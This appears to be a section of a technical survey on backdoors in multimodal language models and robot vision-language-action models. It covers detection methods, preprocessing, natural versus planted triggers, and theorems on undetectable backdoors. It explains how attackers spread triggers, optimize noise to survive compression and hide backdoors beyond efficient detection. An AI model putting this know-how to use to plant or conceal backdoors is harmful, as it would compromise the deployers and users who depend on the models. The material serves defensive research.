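STRIP changes the image and checks whether the output stays the same. Rong, Huang and colleagues change the question instead, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (AAAI 2026). They found that a backdoored LLaVA paid more attention to the image and less to the text when a patch trigger was present. If the image alone determines the answer, changing the question should have little effect.

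Their method, Trap on Text, replaces every token in the question with a random one and runs the model again. It first checks whether the two answers share a phrase of at least a set length. If they do, it compares the model's confidence in them using

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v),

where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t, and T is the length of the answer. H is low when the model is sure of each word. A clean model usually becomes less sure when the question turns into nonsense, so a small difference between the two values of H suggests a backdoor.

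Suppose the question is how many cats are in a picture. A clean model might answer "two" to the original question and give a quite different answer to the scrambled one. A backdoored model that receives a picture with the trigger refuses both times, with similar confidence.

The Trap on Text defence was tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, both fine-tuned on data in which 10% of the examples had a trigger and a fixed refusal. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 91.2% to 98.9% of the time when the trigger was a patch, and at least 99.5% of the time when it was a second picture blended into the first. Trap on Text reduced these rates to at most 0.3% for the patch and zero for the blended picture. Accuracy on clean questions fell by 0.01 percentage points in one setting and did not fall in the other seven.

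The blended picture covers the whole image, so the method doesn't depend on finding a small region. It also worked against attacks planted with fewer examples. With 1% of the data poisoned, the patch still succeeded 4.8% of the time and the blended picture 1.7%.

The team tried two ways around the defence. When the attacker varied the wording of the refusal, the success rate rose to 3.8% for the patch and 4.5% for the blended picture. When the attack required an extra word in the question as well as the image trigger, the rates were 4.5% and 0.7%. The second test is weaker evidence for the defence than the low rates suggest, because that attack worked only 32.0% and 21.8% of the time without any defence.

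The excellent results on clean questions may also be partly due to the two test sets, ScienceQA and IconQA, where the answer depends heavily on the question. If a user asks for a description of a photograph, a clean model might still describe it when the request is replaced with random words. The check would then have to rely on the difference in confidence.

Some attacks also violate the method's central assumption. Replacing every token removes AnyDoor's trigger word, so the attacker's sentence should disappear from the second answer, making the image look clean. Answers about BadVision's false scene should change with the question, much as they would for an ordinary photograph. Rong and colleagues did not test either attack or any trigger made of faint optimized noise.

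### Finding the region that controls a robot

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove a trigger as well as detect it. It protects robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. It needs access to the model's internal states and a small set of clean runs, but no triggered examples or retraining.

The detector estimates the model's uncertainty for each part of the image at each layer. It converts the internal vector into scores z₁ to z_V for the V possible output tokens and computes

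U = V / (S + V), with S = Σₖ (exp(zₖ) + 1).

High scores make S large and the uncertainty U small. In a normal scene, U differs between the object the robot has to pick up, the table and the background. When a trigger is present, these differences shrink in the later layers. TrustVLA combines this signal with two others from the layers' uncertainty values and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set on clean runs.

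TrustVLA then searches for the trigger among the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention in the layers that determine the movement. It covers small groups of these parts in turn and recalculates the total. If covering a group brings the total back to normal, TrustVLA fills in that region to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the model. The region is at most 16 of the 256 parts, or about 6% of the image.

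The main tests used OpenVLA, an open robot model, and two attacks, BadVLA and the newer INFUSE. The detector caught 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. Without a defence, the robot failed every task when the trigger was present. After the repair, it completed 84.0% to 97.6% of tasks under BadVLA and 86.6% to 97.4% under INFUSE, depending on the set of tasks.

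Most of the remaining failures came from repairing the wrong region. The robot completed an average of 96.1% of tasks when the team gave the system the true location of BadVLA's trigger, compared with 90.2% when the system had to find the trigger itself.

The team also tested a different model, π0.5, on a real robot arm, with a purple block as the trigger. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30.

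| Condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored model, trigger present | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored model with TrustVLA, trigger present | 15 | 24 |

TrustVLA recovered most of the lost performance, though the backdoored model was already noticeably worse than the clean one at moving strawberries.

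The monitor needs enough clean runs to avoid false alarms. In a separate test on recorded data, the false alarm rate was 17.2% when the team set the threshold with five clean samples and 2.5% with 40. Monitoring is fairly fast, adding about 6 to 21 milliseconds to a decision that takes roughly 105.

Fu and colleagues use the term "boundary cases" for triggers that act like a filter over the whole image and for semantic triggers that are inseparable from the objects in the task. They intend TrustVLA to stop the robot in these cases, because there is no small region for TrustVLA to repair. For example, if the trigger is an open drawer that the robot has to use, painting over the drawer would ruin the task.

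Detection might still work for such triggers, because the uncertainty signal doesn't require the trigger to be small, but Fu and colleagues report no results for them. They also tested a BadVLA attacker who trained the model to keep its uncertainty pattern normal, and TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered runs at each of two settings. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one set of tasks, and the attacker didn't also try to stop TrustVLA from finding the region.

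### Compression, blur and added noise

Image processing can disable a trigger without detecting it. Suppose a photograph x carries a pattern u, and a blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Since averaging is linear,

blur(x + u) = blur(x) + blur(u),

and only the blurred pattern reaches the model. If the pattern switches randomly between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next, averaging over squares of three by three pixels reduces its typical strength from 8 to about 2.7. Shrinking the image has a similar effect. A pattern that changes slowly across the picture survives much better, because neighbouring pixels have almost the same value.

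JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, represents each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave. If the rounding step is 10, a wave of strength 100 that the attacker has raised to 104 goes back to 100. Rounding can occasionally enlarge the attacker's change, since raising 93 to 97 changes the result from 90 to 100. But an attacker who has tuned thousands of tiny changes to work together can't be sure that enough of them will survive.

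The effect of added noise is harder to explain this way, because random noise would mostly cancel out in a linear model. Real encoders aren't linear, so noise can change how they respond to the pattern itself.

Gaussian noise reduced the success rate of AnyDoor's visible border attack from 95.5% to 45.5% on images generated by DALL-E 3, but only from 89.5% to 74.0% on the photographs in VQAv2, according to Lu and colleagues. Cropping and resizing made little difference. That can't hold for every crop, since one that removed the six-pixel-wide border would remove the whole pattern.

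BadVision's noise is much fainter, and Liu and Zhang accept that common transformations may destroy it. By contrast, Prodhan and colleagues say FreqDoor remains effective under common preprocessing, though their results only partly support this.

| Model and test set | No processing | JPEG | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, Flickr8k | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| BLIP-2, COCO | 89.3% | 55.9% | 57.6% |
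| InstructBLIP, Flickr8k | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| InstructBLIP, COCO | 83.6% | 59.1% | 75.4% |
| LLaVA, Flickr8k | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |
| LLaVA, COCO | 54.5% | 51.6% | 9.8% |

A backdoor that works half the time after compression is still dangerous. But blurring nearly disabled FreqDoor on LLaVA, which is puzzling because the attack's effect comes mainly from low spatial frequencies, and a blur should largely preserve those. LLaVA may have learned to respond to the trigger only in sharp images, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

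Processing inputs does much less against strong, visible triggers. In Fu and colleagues' robot experiments, BadVLA and INFUSE remained fully effective after heavy JPEG compression and after added noise. The noise also made the robot fail more often on the hardest tasks when no trigger was present, with the BadVLA model's success rate falling from 94.0% to 85.0%.

Rong and colleagues tested three more elaborate methods that use a generative model to clean an image. DiffPure, for instance, adds noise to the image and then uses the model to remove it, which is meant to remove the trigger too. The table shows the range of attack success rates across their two models and two datasets.

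| Cleaning method | Patch | Blended second picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2–98.9% | 99.6–100% |
| DiffPure | 77.5–84.2% | 77.2–99.1% |
| ZIP | 69.3–75.7% | 89.4–96.8% |
| SampDetox | 89.4–98.4% | 86.7–99.9% |

None of the three defenses came close to stopping either attack. DiffPure also lowered InternVL's accuracy on clean ScienceQA questions from 98.1% to 86.1%. The blended picture mostly survived even though it covers the whole image, probably because it contains large shapes that a cleaning method treats as part of the scene. Whether a spread-out trigger survives cleaning therefore also depends on its strength and how much of it is fine detail.

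Attackers can also optimize the noise to survive processing. If they know that a website compresses uploads, for example, they could include compression in the optimization, although the noise would then probably have to change the image more.

### Where a trigger is and what it does

The checks differ in how much they assume about location, and several combine the two kinds of assumption.

| Method | What has to be true of the attack | Location or effect? |
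|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | It shifts the vectors of a minority of examples in one direction | Effect |
| Object lists and crops for CLIP | CLIP names an object that isn't there, and one region is responsible | Effect, then location |
| Cross-view training, Fang and colleagues | The output stays the same when a small region changes | Mainly effect |
| STRIP | The output stays the same when another image is superimposed | Effect |
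| Trap on Text, Rong and colleagues | The answer stays the same when the question changes | Effect |
| TrustVLA's alarm, Fu and colleagues | The model's uncertainty becomes unusually uniform | Effect |
| TrustVLA's repair, Fu and colleagues | Covering a small region restores normal behaviour | Location |

Blurring and compression fit neither category because their effectiveness depends on the form of the signal. They work best when the attack relies on weak, fine detail.

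An attacker can defeat a location check by spreading the trigger out, without necessarily changing what the attack achieves. Evading an effect check often limits what the attacker can do. For instance, if the model repeats one sentence whenever the image contains the trigger, it gives the same answer to every question, which the check can detect. BadVision avoids this problem by making the model respond to a false scene, but the attacker then has less control over the exact words.

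Trap on Text reveals less about AnyDoor, because it removes the trigger word, which is in the question. A defender could instead replace only some of the words and repeat the test several times. Whenever the trigger word remained, the model would keep returning the attacker's sentence even as the rest of the question changed. Repeating the test would take more computation, and clean models would also react less when fewer words were replaced, since Rong and colleagues found that these models' uncertainty rose with the share of words replaced. Nobody appears to have tried this against AnyDoor.

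## Telling a planted backdoor from a natural weakness

Trigger inversion searches for a small change that has a large effect on a model's output, which defenders treat as a sign of a backdoor. But universal noise can also mislead models that nobody has tampered with, so the search may find a natural weakness instead. A defender who finds a working trigger still has to determine whether an attacker planted it.

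### Backdoor-like behaviour in clean models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models that developers had put online, most of them image classifiers. They found 315 "natural backdoors", at least one in every model. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made one image classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to the same class. Inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the output of a film-review classifier on 90% of test reviews.

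Tao and colleagues say a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs, but one fixed transformation makes it misclassify most inputs as a chosen class while a person still classifies the altered inputs correctly. This counts as a backdoor whether or not anyone planted it, just as a security hole in a program is a vulnerability even if the programmer left it by accident. The count of 315 depends on how large a change the researchers allowed. It also includes triggers that work on only one class, such as one that makes a model classify cats as birds, which is easier than misleading the model on every image.

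More recently, Wang and colleagues found a natural backdoor in OpenAI's official release of CLIP while testing AMDET, their method of searching for trigger words in text encoders. The backdoor was an optimized vector. When they inserted it into different prompts for an image generator, the generator produced almost the same picture every time, regardless of the rest of the prompt. They compare this weakness to universal adversarial perturbations. It affects CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use.

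### What this does to false alarms

The size of a trigger doesn't show whether somebody planted it. The natural patch that Tao and colleagues found was about a fifth the size of a planted patch they used for comparison. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, and even those would be false alarms for anyone looking only for planted backdoors.

AMDET tries to separate the two by examining how the loss L changes around the vector v that the search has found. For a small step d,

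L(v + d) ≈ L(v) + ∇L(v) · d + ½ dᵀHd,

where H contains the second derivatives. In backdoored models the loss usually rises smoothly in every direction, like the sides of a bowl. In clean models the surface is lopsided, and some of its curvatures are negative. AMDET raises an alarm only if at least 80% of the curvatures it measures are positive.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the bowl forms because training optimized the backdoor explicitly, while the natural weakness emerged only during the search. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because AMDET finds v by the same search in both cases. The difference in shape may still be real, but it only partly separates backdoored models from clean ones. The table shows one of their smaller tests on CLIP. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

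| Curvatures that must be positive | Backdoored models flagged | Share of alarms that were correct | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 63.4% | about 58% |
| 70% | 100% | 69.0% | about 45% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 75.7% | about 31% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 78.4% | about 25% |

At the 80% setting, a backdoored model is about three times as likely as a clean one to set off an alarm. AMDET did better in its main tests, but even there an alarm was a reason to investigate further, not proof of an attack.

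Comparing the model with a trusted earlier copy is a better test. If the trigger works equally well on both copies, whoever modified the later one probably didn't plant it. A white square or a made-up word that works only on the later copy is much stronger evidence of tampering. Optimized triggers are harder to judge, because BadCLIP's patch and BadVision's noise build on responses that the clean encoder already has. An investigator would have to compare how strongly the two copies respond, and ordinary fine-tuning can change that too.

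### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

A search can also miss a real backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that this is sometimes unavoidable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They consider a client who pays a supplier to train a classifier with two possible answers. The supplier keeps a secret key and can use it to turn any input x into a similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem can tell the supplier's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

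Their first result concerns a client who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It has three steps:

1. One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and they make digital signatures possible. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can forge one.
2. The supplier can build a signature check into any classifier. The check looks for a valid signature in the fine details of the input and changes the answer only if it finds one.
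3. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid signature. The client therefore can't find a single input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree.

This applies to every classifier. Reading the weights doesn't help the client find a triggering input either, so trigger inversion would fail. But a client who reads the weights might notice the signature check, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

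The second result covers a client who sees all the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer,

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ) ).

1. The honest procedure, called random Fourier features, draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ.
2. Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. If so, it is possible to generate vectors with a secret regularity that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones.
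3. The supplier uses such vectors for gᵢ and follows the rest of the procedure honestly. Adding a small pattern based on the secret to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the answer.
4. Suppose an efficient detector could recognize the resulting network. Anyone could then train a network on a set of vectors and use the detector to learn whether the vectors were truly random, which contradicts the second step.

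A similar argument covers random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. It assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

In the second construction, the supplier adds the same small pattern to every input, much like a noise trigger. Anyone who obtains an input both with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and reuse it. The signature-based backdoor avoids this weakness because examples of signed inputs don't help anyone sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could have this protection and also be undetectable to someone who sees the weights.

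### How far the theorems reach

Neither type of network in the second result resembles LLaVA, in which training adjusts many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and they did not establish whether the backdoor would survive further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models but relies on obfuscation, a way of making a program unreadable without changing what it does. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) write in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the known methods for the kind of obfuscation it needs are still impractical.

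Choudhary and colleagues instead attack ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. They hide the backdoor beneath random noise in some of the weights, and prove that distinguishing the result from a clean model with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the tests, where

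advantage = | 2 · P(correct guess) − 1 |.

An advantage of 0.12 corresponds to being right about 56% of the time.

The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy clean model, not with the file that the original developer released. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy model because that model classifies every image as the original does. A cautious buyer doesn't have to meet that standard, and can reject any file with unexplained noise in its weights and download another.

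The measured accuracy also appears to conflict with the proof. The backdoored models were 1.5 to about 8 points less accurate than the originals. If the noisy clean models matched the originals on every image, a tester who knew the original accuracy could use a drop of several points to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones. The guarantee holds in the limit as the layers become wider, so it may not apply to networks of the size tested.

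For backdoors planted by poisoning, a newer result favours the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The poisoned model has to learn which inputs contain the trigger, so

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on the labelled examples gives the attacker's output for x, and 0 otherwise

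is itself a classifier for triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four text-only language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples and a rule that depended on one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, accuracy stayed near 50% for both the attacker's and the defender's models.

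This doesn't solve detection, because a defender who has just downloaded a model has no labelled examples of its trigger. Trigger inversion can sometimes supply them. In Kaneko's tests, it worked as well as the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but mostly failed when the trigger required ten. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights or optimize the training inputs against it.

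### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing one's hands removes germs without first detecting them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this analogy for defences that neutralize a backdoor whether or not anyone can find it. Their method comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and runs

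P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) ).

The u cancels out. Each of the three calls receives essentially random numbers, so all three are correct about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

To apply the same idea to a classifier or predictor, the defender queries the model on random, typical inputs, where it is usually right, and works out the answer for the suspicious input from those results. The model never receives the suspicious input itself. This method requires no access to the weights and no assumption about how the attacker built the model, but the correct answers must have a known mathematical structure. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

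Describing photographs has no such known structure, so nobody can calculate the right caption for one photograph from the right captions for several random ones. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach might eventually work on real models. Those results don't yet give LLaVA's users a defence.

Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input requires weaker assumptions about the correct answers. The 2022 paper proves that this can neutralize a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the added noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one, so that the model gets the noisy copies wrong too.

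Fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change its weights. This would defeat fine-tuning, although a developer would quickly notice that training had no effect. In more practical tests, Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some configurations but not others. The imperceptible attack in *IU* (2026) remained highly effective after fine-tuning, after fine-pruning (which also removes neurons) and after NAD, another cleaning method.

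Tao and colleagues had more success with model hardening, which retrains a model on triggers that the defender finds by searching it. This removed the kinds of weakness they studied and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The defender doesn't have to decide whether somebody planted those triggers, but does have to find triggers of the right kind, which BadVision shows an attacker can make difficult.

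### When the origin matters

A defender who only needs to stop a harmful output can treat a planted backdoor and a natural weakness in much the same way at first, by blocking the trigger, hardening the model or taking it out of service. The origin matters when choosing a replacement, because a clean copy of the same encoder removes a planted backdoor but still has the encoder's natural weaknesses. Anyone who can search the encoder can exploit those weaknesses, whereas a planted backdoor may depend on a secret that only the attacker has.

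An investigator needs more than a working trigger to establish intent. Even a trigger that produces an exact sentence may prove little, because AnyDoor produced chosen sentences from an unmodified LLaVA. If the investigator searched for a trigger that produces a particular sentence, the search may have created the effect. A phishing link that appears without anyone having searched for it is much harder to explain as a natural weakness. Poisoned examples in the training files, or a trigger that has no effect on the original model, would strengthen the case that the backdoor was planted.

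Finding no sign of tampering doesn't prove that the supplier is honest. In the backdoor based on random Fourier features, even a full record of the training data and computations could look normal, because the supplier tampered only with the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client provide those numbers, or that several parties generate them together, and that the supplier prove it ran the agreed procedure. This would be expensive, and it suits cases where the supplier only rents out computing power. If the client also relies on the supplier to design the training, there is no agreed procedure to check.
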